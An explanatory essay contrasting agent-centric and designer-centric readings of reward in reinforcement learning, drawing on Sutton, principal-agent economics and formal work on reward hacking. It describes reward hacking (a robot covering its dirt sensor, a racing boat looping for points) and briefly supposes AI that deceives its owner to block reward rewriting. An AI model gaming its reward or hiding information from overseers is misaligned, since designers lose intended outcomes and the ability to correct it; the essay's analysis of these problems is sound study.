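# Whose Goal Is the Reward? Agent-Centric and Designer-Centric Readings of Reward in Reinforcement Learning

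## Reward, and two ways to say what counts as success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical score. In supervised learning, the more familiar branch, people give the program examples with the right answers. A reinforcement learner instead tries an action, receives a number, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that led to higher totals. Researchers have taught robots to walk this way, with a reward proportional to forward motion. Developers now also apply the method to large language models, and Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), devotes a chapter to this use.

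A reinforcement learning program can collect a great deal of reward while the person who decided what earns reward gets little of what they wanted. Researchers describe this outcome differently. Some treat reward as the agent's own goal, so a program with a high total has succeeded. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and co-author of a leading textbook on the subject, is the best-known proponent of this view. Others treat reward as a stand-in for what the designer wants, so the same program may have failed.

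### The basic terms

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, divide the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current condition, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The book's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is named after the standard mathematical setting, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

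The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy can be as simple as a table with one action for each state, but in general it gives a probability for each action.

The reward function is the rule that determines which number the agent receives in which circumstances, and the reward signal is the number it actually receives at a given step. One of the textbook's running examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It gets 1 for each can, −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it, and 0 otherwise. That rule is the reward function, and the ones, zeros and minus threes the robot receives over an afternoon are the reward signal.

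What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time. For a task with a natural end, such as a game of chess, a plain sum will do. For a task without one, the plain sum can grow without limit: a robot that earns 1 at every step for ever has an infinite total, and so does a robot that earns 2, which leaves no way to rank them. The usual remedy is to discount. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so that the return from step t onwards is

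Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

When γ is 0, only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones. If the reward is 1 at every step, the discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In the handbook article *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto justifies discounting as a matter of convenience, because it is mathematically the simplest way to handle interactions of unbounded length.

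A value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows a certain policy. A state's value can differ from the reward for leaving it. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an agent that moves at random on a grid of 25 squares, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for each attempt to step off the edge. Leaving one special square gives a reward of 10, but the square's value is only 8.8 because the move puts the agent beside the edge, where penalties are likely. Another special square gives a reward of 5 and has a value of 5.3, because the agent lands on a square with positive value.

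The environment supplies rewards directly, but the agent must estimate values from experience and keep revising them. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, therefore calls rewards "primary" and values, as predictions of reward, secondary. The agent still chooses actions by value, picking the one it currently predicts will lead to the most reward, and that prediction can be wrong. "Value function" below means this learned prediction.

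### The reward hypothesis and McCarthy's definition

These definitions describe a kind of optimisation problem. Sutton makes a much larger claim with the reward hypothesis, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is adequately described as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number that the agent receives. On this hypothesis, a person who wants a career, a family and a clean conscience would in effect have one quantity to maximise, which combines all three. The hypothesis also requires outcomes to be combined by adding them up over time and averaging them over chance.

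The hypothesis is contested. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three dogmas. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions that preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without accepting or rejecting it outright.

Reward in this sense also differs from pleasure. Sutton and Barto compare the two only as a loose analogy from biology. In his account of a public discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, Taha describes an athlete who accepts pain in training for a later achievement. If the athlete maximises achievement, the reward is good even though the bodily signal is bad. The formalism does not require an agent to feel anything when it receives a reward of 1.

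The hypothesis matters for artificial intelligence because John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" (*What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2007). The word "computational" excludes things such as strength or wealth, which also help to achieve goals. Sutton uses almost the same definition. In a discussion that AIhub transcribed, he answered a more elaborate account of general intelligence by calling intelligence "a simpler thing" and repeating McCarthy's phrase. Bowling and colleagues point out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and every goal amounts to maximising reward, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build an artificial intelligence.

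McCarthy's definition does not explain what it means to have a goal. Sutton took this up in a 2016 note, which Andy Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Sutton says that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way is useful for understanding its behaviour. Whether a system has a goal then depends partly on the observer, so a thermostat may have one for some observers and purposes but not for others.

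### Where the reward comes from, and whose goal it expresses

Sutton and Barto treat reward as coming from outside the agent, even when the hardware that computes it is inside the robot's casing. They count whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, and also the computation of its reward, because that computation "defines the task facing the agent". An agent that could set its reward to any number would have no task. The boundary depends on control, not knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still find it hard to earn, just as a person may know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve one.

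This settles where the reward comes from, but not whose goal it expresses. Sutton and Barto give both answers within about a page of their textbook. They first write that the agent's goal is to maximise the total reward it receives. They then warn designers that the rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished", since the reward signal is how the designer tells the agent what to achieve.

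One of their exercises shows how the two can differ. A designer gives a maze robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, but after a while the robot is getting no better at escaping, and the reader has to explain why. The likely answer is that a slow escape earns the same total of 1 as a quick one, so a robot that wanders for an hour before escaping already has the highest possible return. The designer wanted the robot to escape quickly, but the reward didn't depend on speed. A penalty of 1 for every step before escape, which the same chapter describes as common practice, would fix this.

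Moving the reward inside the agent does not settle whose goal it is either. Murphy draws the basic diagram with an agent that computes its reward internally, by comparing its own state with a goal it holds. The agent's task is still to maximise an expected sum of rewards, and a designer may well have written the internal goal. Bowling and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the wording of the hypothesis, which refers to a "received" signal. If the signal is part of what the agent observes, or something it can compute from its observations, they call the goal subjective, meaning that the agent doing the maximising also holds the preferences. If an outside observer supplies the signal as an extra number, they call the goal objective, and the preferences belong to a designer.

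### A cleaning robot with a dirt sensor

In an invented example, a household robot receives a reward each hour from its own dirt sensor. The reward is 1 if the sensor registers no dirt and less if it registers some, and the discount factor is 0.9 per hour. The robot's owner is the designer, the person who sets the reward and on whose behalf the robot is meant to act.

Suppose the robot has two policies. It can clean, and the sensor then gives a reward of 0.6 an hour, because some dirt always remains. Cleaning is also worth 0.6 an hour to the owner, so the sensor measures its value perfectly. Or the robot can cover the sensor. Fitting the cover takes the first hour and brings no reward, and from then on the sensor registers no dirt and gives a reward of 1 an hour. This policy is worth 0 to the owner throughout.

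The return from cleaning is 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.6 × 10 = 6. Covering earns nothing in the first hour and 1 in every hour after that, so its return is 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. If we discount the owner's hours at the same rate, cleaning is worth 6 to the owner and covering is worth 0.

| Policy | Reward per hour | Return | Worth to the owner per hour | Total worth to the owner |
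|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Cover the sensor | 0 in the first hour, then 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The formalism allows the robot to cover the sensor. Doing so changes the state of the world, as removing dirt does, but leaves the reward function unchanged, since it still rewards whatever the sensor registers. The reward and the owner's benefit agree hour by hour under the cleaning policy and differ only under the policy of covering the sensor, so the problem isn't how the sensor scores cleaning.

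The ranking by return depends on the discount. The return is 0.6/(1 − γ) from cleaning and γ/(1 − γ) from covering, so covering has the higher return only when γ is above 0.6. At 0.5, cleaning returns 1.2 and covering returns 1, so a robot that maximised its return would clean. At 0.9, covering has the higher running total by the end of the third hour, 1.71 against 1.63. A more far-sighted robot has more to gain from the cover, although the owner's view of it has not changed.

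The returns of 6 and 9 are properties of the two policies and do not predict which one a trained robot will follow. A robot that has never covered its sensor has never received the reward of 1 an hour that follows, so its value function may not reflect that reward.

People can agree that covering the sensor yields a return of 9 and gives the owner nothing, yet disagree about whether it counts as success. On the **agent-centric reading**, reward defines the agent's own goal, and success is the return the agent obtains. The robot therefore does better to cover the sensor, for a return of 9, than to clean, for a return of 6. On the **designer-centric reading**, reward is a designer's instrument, and success is getting what the designer wanted. The robot then does better to clean, because the owner gets 6 from cleaning and 0 from covering the sensor.

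Both readings can be true of the same robot. The robot may have its return as a goal, at least in the sense that an observer can best predict its behaviour by assuming it does, and the owner may have installed the reward only to get clean floors. Similarly, an employee can work for the wage while the employer pays the wage to get the work done. If such a robot covers its sensor, it succeeds at its own goal and fails at the owner's. These two statements contradict each other only if they leave out whose goal is meant.

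## Reward as the agent's own goal

Sutton's account of reward starts from creatures like the squirrel, which, unlike an employee or a cleaning robot, has no employer or owner. He came to the subject through the psychology of animal learning. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, he says it is obvious that animals learn by reward and penalty, and amazing that artificial intelligence once had no place for the idea.

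### Right and wrong without a teacher

Sutton explained his view at length in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, while arguing against large language models as a route to intelligence. These models first learn by predicting the next piece of text in a huge amount of human writing, so their training examples show what a person said in a given situation. Sutton objects that this training doesn't define a right thing to say. He argues that a system that learns throughout its life needs a way to tell from the results of its actions whether it acted well, and that reward provides that test: "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward."

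In his view, knowledge depends on the same test. People can give an agent prior knowledge, such as the advice to keep its king safe in chess, but this is only a first guess about the truth, and the agent can check it only if something counts as the truth. He told Patel, "Without a goal, there's no sense of right or wrong or better or worse."

Patel replied that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next word or part of a word. Sutton said this was not a goal, because predicting the text does not influence it. When Patel raised the models that solve olympiad mathematics problems, Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, though he thinks learning how the physical world works is very different. His argument therefore applies to systems that only imitate, and does not show that a language model lacks a goal once developers have also trained it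 on reward.

"Right" in this argument means correct for the task, as a chess move can be right, not morally right. When Patel asked what reward function a general agent should have, Sutton called it "arbitrary". A chess player's reward is for winning, and a squirrel's may have to do with getting nuts. He suggested avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure for animals in general, and would add a component for understanding one's environment better. The theory describes how an agent pursues its reward but does not specify what that reward is.

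Patel also raised a worry from the philosopher Toby Ord. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, had to learn each game separately, so perhaps reinforcement learning can teach only one thing at a time. Sutton answered that his standard example of an agent is a person, who lives in one world. He regards chess and Atari games as situations within that person's life rather than as separate tasks. Such an agent has the same reward function throughout its life.

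Sutton also explains conflicting desires this way. He told Hanson that people have to choose between them, since someone who buys a fancy car may not be able to afford a nice place to live. Because people do manage to choose, Sutton thinks they are comparing strategies for reaching one ultimate goal. This inference is weaker than he makes it sound, because a person can settle a conflict between two goals by habit, by a rule or by tossing a coin, without measuring both on a common scale. Skalse and Abate go further in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022), arguing that no single-number reward can express certain kinds of task, including some with several objectives.

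### "Reward is enough"

Sutton made a larger claim with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup in *Reward is enough* (2021). They hypothesise that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that researchers study. The usual alternative gives each ability its own goal. For perception the goal is recognising objects, for language it is parsing and sentiment analysis, and for social intelligence it is finding a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing strategy alone. *Reward is enough* replaces all of these with one general objective, maximising reward.

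Sutton believes this because simple goals can produce complicated behaviour. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, had winning as its only goal, and he says it learned subtle concepts such as the safety of a position. Evolution started with reproduction and produced every organism. A squirrel rewarded only for getting nuts still has to see, climb, remember and outwit competitors, because nuts are hard to get.

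The paper's title is a stronger claim than the one Sutton defends. When Hanson complained that the paper doesn't address how an agent builds an internal model of the world, Sutton agreed, and said that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it. He compared this with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Sutton places reinforcement learning at the first of these levels. McGill University's lecture slides based on the paper, *Reward is Enough*, suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title, which doesn't commit anyone to representing goals as a single number.

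Glukhov (2022) objects to the reduction itself in *Reward is not enough*, tracing it to *Homo economicus*, the purely self-interested person of economic theory, and to radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement. Sutton had already answered the charge of behaviourism when Hanson raised it. He replied that, as he understood it, behaviourists refused to talk about the inner workings of the mind, whereas AI researchers study little else. He also accepted that people may be "really complicated reward maximisers", and saw nothing demeaning in it.

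Hanson's best evidence against Sutton came from animal experiments in the 1970s. Researchers trained animals to press a lever several times for food, then put a bowl of free food at the back of the cage. The animals mostly ignored the bowl and kept pressing. When the researchers locked the lever, the animals ate some of the free food, then went back to see whether the lever worked again. This effort would make no sense if food were the whole reward. Sutton replied that "we don't know what our rewards are", and that they probably include the value of understanding the world. He called the single-number view of reward his null hypothesis, which he would keep for as long as he could.

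That reply protects the hypothesis but leaves it explaining little about animals. If an observer may add a new component to the reward whenever an animal does something unexpected, almost any behaviour will count as maximising reward. This is less of a problem for machines, since someone wrote the reward function and anyone with access to it can compare it with what the machine does.

### What the reading makes possible

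A supervisor who teaches by example has to know the right answer, and often nobody does. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton points out that a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell the pupil which muscles to move to say "Paris". Javed, his former student, adds that copying another person's movements exactly would produce a different sound, because people's bodies differ. A learner that can tell whether the sound came out well does not need the example.

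This leaves the difficulty that reward may come long after the action that earned it. A chess program gets nothing until the game ends. Sutton's solution is temporal-difference learning, in which the agent learns from changes in its own predictions. After each step, it computes

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

Here V is the value function, Sₜ is the state at step t, and δₜ (delta) is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse things now look than the agent predicted. Suppose a win gives a reward of 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, with no discounting. A chess program values its position at 0.2, then captures a bishop and raises the value to 0.5. The reward is still 0, so the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and this positive error reinforces the capture at once. If the program then blunders into checkmate, the reward is −1 and no further reward can follow, so the error is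 −1 + 0 − 0.5 = −1.5. The program then lowers its estimate of the position it had valued at 0.5.

Sutton gave Patel the example of someone who founds a company. The payoff may take ten years, but every sign of progress raises the founder's prediction of success and rewards the steps that led to it. Because the agent's own predictions evaluate the intermediate steps, no supervisor has to mark them.

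The same account covers animals that nobody designed. Sutton and Barto's opening chapter describes a gazelle that struggles to its feet minutes after birth and is running half an hour later. Vanderbilt University's *Intro to RL* (2019), a set of slides on that chapter, compares the gazelle with a trash-collecting robot. Both pursue a goal in an uncertain environment and improve with experience. To judge the gazelle's running, we need to know what it is trying to do, but we don't need to know whether anyone else wanted it to run.

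An agent with this kind of standard can also keep learning after its release. Sutton now most wants to build such an agent, and he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to do so. They argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. If so, no amount of training before release can cover everything an agent will meet, and it will have to adapt to the part of the world it encounters. Sutton complains to Sequoia Capital that a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, never change while people use it. Javed concedes that some coding tools do update their weights from users' data, but in large batches, so no single user can teach the system anything particular.

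The proposed design, Oak (for Options and Knowledge), rests on three principles, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"*: the agent starts with no knowledge of any particular world; it learns only by observing, acting and receiving rewards; and the reward hypothesis holds for all its goals. Sutton says Oak is still out of reach because current algorithms tend to overwrite old learning with new. Abel and colleagues list as dogmas both the reward hypothesis and the habit of treating learning as finding the solution to a task, which they think should be replaced by continual adaptation. Sutton shares their view of learning but keeps the reward hypothesis.

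An agent can learn throughout its life only if it keeps receiving reward. If a person in a laboratory rewards a robot by pressing a button, the reward stops when the robot leaves. The robot must either compute its own reward, as an animal does, or go somewhere that continues to supply it. Whether an agent is independent of a supervisor therefore depends on how its reward is supplied, not on whether reward is called the agent's own goal.

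### The mistakes an agent can still make

On the agent-centric reading, an agent succeeds by getting reward, but it can still be wrong about how to get it. Suppose the cleaning robot fits the sensor cover once, gets no reward in the first hour, removes it, and from then on predicts that covers are worthless. The owner is delighted that it goes back to cleaning, but on this reading the robot has made a mistake, since it gets a return of 6 when it could have 9.

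The agent's mistake is in its value function. An agent may also have a false model of what its actions will cause, or a policy that has not yet been updated to match its predictions. Sutton told Patel that current methods are especially bad at generalising, that is, applying what they learned in one state to another. A network can find a solution that works in every situation it has encountered but fails in a new one. An agent that has learned to pursue something that merely accompanied reward in the past also falls short by this standard.

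Sutton also worries about threats to an agent's identity. A digital mind might send out copies of itself to learn about a subject such as Indonesia, then absorb what they bring back. He warned Patel that the imported material could contain viruses or "hidden goals" and could change the mind that took it in, or even destroy it. Such a change is a loss by the agent's original reward function. If the change also replaced that function, the altered agent might score very well by the new one, and the agent-centric reading would then need a way to determine which function is the agent's own.

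On this reading, an agent cannot make the mistake of pursuing the wrong reward. A reward function can be wrong only by some separate standard, and an arbitrary reward function has no such standard to meet. A squirrel, for example, does not have the wrong goals just because it doesn't play chess. The robot's owner wants clean floors, but on this reading that is not a standard for judging the robot's reward function.

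### Task, want and good

People who speak of reward as the agent's own goal may be making any of three claims:

- **Task:** reward defines what the agent is scored on.
- **Want:** reward is what the agent is trying to get.
- **Good:** reward makes the agent better off.

For the cleaning robot, the claim about the task is true by construction, because the owner chose the rule that sets its score.

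On Dennett's test, which Sutton adopts, what the robot wants depends on which description best fits its behaviour. While the robot is cleaning, "it wants a high sensor reading" and "it wants a clean floor" predict the same behaviour. Suppose the sensor jams and reports no dirt whatever the robot does, and the robot has time to learn this. The first description fits better if the robot stops cleaning, and the second fits better if it keeps cleaning, although the reward function is the same in both cases. Only experiments can show which description fits a real trained system, and later sections report some.

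The reward numbers alone don't show what is good for the robot. If the owner subtracts 1 from every hourly reward, then with a discount factor of 0.9 every return falls by 10, so cleaning now returns −4 and covering returns −1. Covering still returns 3 more than cleaning, and a robot that maximised its return would act exactly as before. But its hourly rewards, which were never negative, are now never positive. If reward measured how well the robot's life was going, the owner would have turned a good life into a bad one without changing anything the robot does. Someone who claims that reward is good for the robot therefore also needs a theory of well-being.

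For the squirrel, even the task is uncertain, because nobody set one. Sutton suggests that it is gathering nuts, but Sutton and Barto's textbook likens reward to a signal generated inside an animal's brain, and a nut is outside it. Natural selection favours producing offspring. A squirrel that gathers more nuts than its neighbours but raises no young does well if the task is gathering nuts and badly if it is reproducing.

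The claim about wanting looks much stronger for a squirrel. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that a squirrel can always get into a bird feeder, whatever obstacles people put in its way, and it is hard to describe this without saying that it wants the food. It is harder to tell whether it wants the food or the reward signal in its brain, since it can hardly get one without the other. The forum post *Reward Is Not Enough* observes that the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate reward signals, seem to do no learning, and that there is a good evolutionary reason for this. If they learned to maximise a signal that they also compute, they could simply turn it up. The squirrel cannot raise the signal this way, so it looks for food.

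In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes that animal minds treat reward signals as evidence rather than as the goal. The evidence is about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and then increase. In standard reinforcement learning, reward both provides the information and serves as the target. If he is right about animals, a squirrel could in principle discount a misleading reward signal, much as we discount what we see in a hall of mirrors.

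What is good for a squirrel can differ from both what it wants and what gives it reward. If someone filled its feeder with a sweet paste that triggered a strong reward signal but had no nutritional value, the squirrel would want the paste and get more reward than ever, but it would go hungry. In the squirrel's usual surroundings, reward and health go together well enough that we rarely need to distinguish them.

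Sutton's arguments most directly support the claim about the task, but some of his remarks go further. He talks to Hanson about the goal that people "really want", and he agrees when Hanson suggests that a future robot should feel a huge sense of well-being as its value function rises. Even this agreement does not equate reward with what is good for the robot, because the feeling would follow the robot's predictions of reward, which can rise while it receives no reward.

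Julia Haas, who works on ethics at DeepMind, pressed him on this part of his view in their 2023 discussion. By Taha's account, she accepted that the reward hypothesis is fundamental to explaining decisions and moral thinking. They used the example of someone who takes their litter home partly because other people approve, and they linked differences in moral judgement between societies to differences in what those societies reward. They also agreed that people do not choose what motivates them, just as someone who likes pizza can't decide to dislike it. That fits the textbook's rule that the agent cannot set its own reward.

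Haas and Sutton disagreed about how reward relates to pleasure and pain, and about whether to recognise AI agents as individuals. Taha does not give Haas's arguments on either point, but both bear on the claim about the good. If reward is closely tied to pleasure, it is easier to argue that reward benefits the agent that receives it. And reward can benefit an AI agent only if the agent is an individual in the relevant sense. Someone who rejects both the close tie to pleasure and the idea that AI agents are individuals can still use reward to define the robot's task.

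### Sutton as a designer

Sutton and Barto wrote their textbook for a reader who wants an agent to do something. In the third chapter, they advise this reader to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program that also gets reward for taking pieces might find a way to take them "even at the cost of losing the game". On a strictly agent-centric reading, that program would be achieving its goal. Sutton and Barto treat its behaviour as a failure because the designer used the reward to specify what the program should achieve.

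They return to the subject in a section on designing reward signals, near the end of the book. They write that an application's success depends strongly on how well the signal "frames the goal of the application's designer". Designing such a signal is easy when the goal is a high score in a well-defined game, but hard for something like a household robot, which needs many skills. They warn that agents can find unexpected ways to make their environments deliver reward, some of them "undesirable, or even dangerous". They call this a longstanding and critical challenge for any method that relies on optimisation, and discuss it again in the book's last section.

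In practice, they say, designers often choose a reward signal by trial and error, watching what the agent learns and changing the signal if the result is poor. The designer's aim is that "the agent's goal matches his or her own". This phrase combines both readings because it attributes a goal to the agent as well as to the designer.

Much of Sutton and Barto's other advice also treats reward as a tool. When rewards are too rare for the agent to learn, they prefer to leave the reward alone and give the agent a rough first guess at its value function, which experience can then correct, rather than add extra rewards for progress. Where an expert is available, a designer can try to infer a reward signal from the expert's behaviour, but can't recover the expert's own signal exactly because many different reward functions would lead to the same behaviour. A program can also search for a good signal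 automatically by trying out candidate reward functions and scoring the trained agents by a separate, higher-level objective. From the standpoint of an application, they write, reward is a parameter of the learning algorithm, which would be an odd way to describe an animal's appetite.

Sutton still thinks this way. In the Oak Lab interview he says that an intelligent assistant has to improve over time and "has to know what you want", and with Silver he has proposed letting users guide an agent's reward. This is consistent with what he told Patel, since both readings can be true of one agent. But designing a reward by trial and error requires a designer who can see the results and still change the signal. An agent that spends its life learning far from its designers will keep pursuing the reward they gave it, even if it contains mistakes.

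## Reward as a designer's imperfect proxy

Designers get reward functions wrong for much the same reasons employers get pay schemes wrong. An employer who wants good work usually can't observe all of it, so he pays for something he can observe and hopes good work comes with it. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal is the person who wants the work done. The agent does the work, has her own interests, and often knows things the principal doesn't, such as how hard she is trying.

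The title of Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975) has become a catchphrase among managers. Kerr thinks that people, like rats and monkeys, find out which activities bring rewards and then do them, or at least pretend to, often neglecting almost everything else. An employer who rewards A should therefore expect employees to do A, even if he hoped for B.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked why many employment contracts specify a fixed wage when economic theory suggested that employers would tie pay to results. Part of the usual explanation was risk, since workers dislike pay that depends on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model that can account for fixed wages even when the employer has good, objective measures of output and the workers respond strongly to incentives. Their explanation relies on the fact that most jobs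 combine several tasks, some of which are easier to measure than others.

Their example is a teacher. Suppose she works 40 hours a week and, on a fixed salary, would spend 10 of them preparing pupils for standardised tests and 30 on everything else, including creative problem-solving. If the school offers a bonus for test scores, only test practice earns her extra money, so she spends more hours on it. Scores go up, but the pupils may be learning less. A more accurate test of the same skills would not help, because the bonus would still pay nothing for the skills the test leaves out. The school may do better to measure scores without paying for them.

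### From contracts to reward functions

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this economics to AI. It starts with an ideal that economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. A reward function has the same form. If the designer could set every value correctly, the agent's incentives would match the designer's objective perfectly.

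Real contracts fall short of this. A buyer may promise $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, but neither side means the deal to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The parties can't foresee everything, drafting more clauses takes time and money, and some facts are impossible to prove to a court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar problems in reward design: designers overlook circumstances, engineering is expensive, and nobody knows how to write some rewards in a form that a program can learn from. They conclude that misspecified reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

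Unlike a contract, which can leave out a case and give the parties something to argue about, a reward function assigns a number to everything that can happen. If the designer never thought about rotten peas, an agent that delivers them still receives whatever reward the formula gives.

The best-known case is a reinforcement learning agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing video game Coast Runners, which Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016. The researchers wanted the boat to get round the course quickly, but rewarded it with the game's points, which came from hitting targets along the way. The boat learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. It had not tampered with anything, and the game counted its points correctly. The boat therefore succeeded on the agent-centric reading of reward but failed on the designer-centric one.

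### What an employee brings to the contract

The comparison with employment fails in an important respect, because an employee has interests before she signs a contract. She may want money, free time and the respect of her colleagues, and the principal has to give her a reason to serve his interests as well. An AI agent has no prior interests, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge, because its designer sets its goal, so on the agent-centric reading the contract is its only interest.

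The designer sets the agent's goal by writing a reward function, but the two can still conflict because that function may differ from what the designer wants. Once training has begun, the agent can earn high reward in ways that leave the designer worse off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call ordinary systems in this position "weakly strategic". They reserve "strongly strategic" for possible future systems that would rewrite their own reward functions, alter their hardware or manipulate people.

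An employee's outside interests also protect her employer. If she is paid for each box she carries across a room and a vase is in the way, she will walk around it even though her contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe such unwritten obligations as implied terms, which law and custom add to every contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

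Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage is hard to apply to machines. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches, perhaps because she cares about her pupils, but a constant reward gives a reinforcement learner no basis for choosing one action over another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a more modest lesson, that the designer of a self-driving car might weaken the reward for speed, which is easy to measure, so that it doesn't outweigh the much less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers.

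"Betray" is a misleading word for what the cleaning robot does when it covers its sensor. A dishonest employee betrays her employer because she agreed to serve his interests and then put her own first. The robot made no such agreement and, on the agent-centric reading, has no interest apart from its reward to put first. The owner has reason to be disappointed, but mainly with the reward function, since the robot does what earns the most reward under it. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) compares this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter when a genie granted the wish exactly.

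The word "betray" would fit better if training had given the robot some goal other than its reward, since it would then have an interest outside the contract, as an employee does. It would also be tempting to speak of betrayal if a robot hid information to prevent its owner from rewriting its reward function, a possibility that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss. Such a robot would be deceiving its owner to keep following the contract he wrote. On the designer-centric reading, "betray" can mean that an agent built to serve someone has acted against them, which requires neither a promise nor a selfish motive.

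### When a proxy can be hacked

Mathematical work on this problem requires two reward functions. The intended objective, r*, scores everything as the designer would want. The proxy reward, r̂, is the function the designer gives the agent. Each policy π has two expected returns, J*(π) under the intended objective and Ĵ(π) under the proxy.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the two functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

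Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the designer's reward if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the designer's return, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists. The household robot's dirt-sensor reward is hackable because covering the sensor instead of cleaning raises the proxy return from 6 to 9 and lowers the owner's total from 6 to 0.

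Leaving something out of a reward function doesn't always make it hackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. The proxy and the owner never rank two sets of clean rooms in opposite orders, so this omission doesn't make the proxy hackable. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the two rooms.

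Even the harmless omission becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose the proxy ignores only the kitchen. A robot that cleans just the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and 0 by the proxy. Another robot rolls a die each day, cleans the whole house if it gets a six, and otherwise does nothing. On average, this is worth 3/6 = 0.5 to the owner and 2/6 ≈ 0.33 by the proxy. The second robot therefore scores higher by the proxy, even though it is worth less to the owner.

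The same trick works in general. If the agent chooses at random between the best policy and the worst policy, we can match the return of any other policy, under either reward function, by adjusting the chance of choosing the best one. To match the kitchen-cleaning robot, that chance has to be 1/3 under the owner's function and 0 under the proxy. Any chance between the two, such as the die's 1/6, produces a mixture that the owner's function ranks below the kitchen-cleaning robot and the proxy ranks above it. The two functions avoid such disagreements only if the two chances are equal for every policy, and then they rank all policies identically.

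That argument allows an agent to pick a plan at random and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues use a harder proof to reach the same result for policies that choose each action from the current state alone. Over the set of all such policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them ranks all policies as equal. A proxy that ranks all policies as equal is safe but useless, because it gives the agent no reason to choose one policy over another.

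The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that come close to the highest possible proxy return, or only policies that are almost free of randomness, because each of these sets contains a continuous range of policies. With a finite set of policies, however, there is always a useful proxy that ranks them differently from the intended objective and still can't be hacked. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend limiting either the policies available to the agent or the amount of optimisation.

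This result is about what could happen, and the definition is strict. A dishwashing robot's proxy would count as hackable if washing another plate earned more reward than solving climate change, even though a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by accident. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, and they wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

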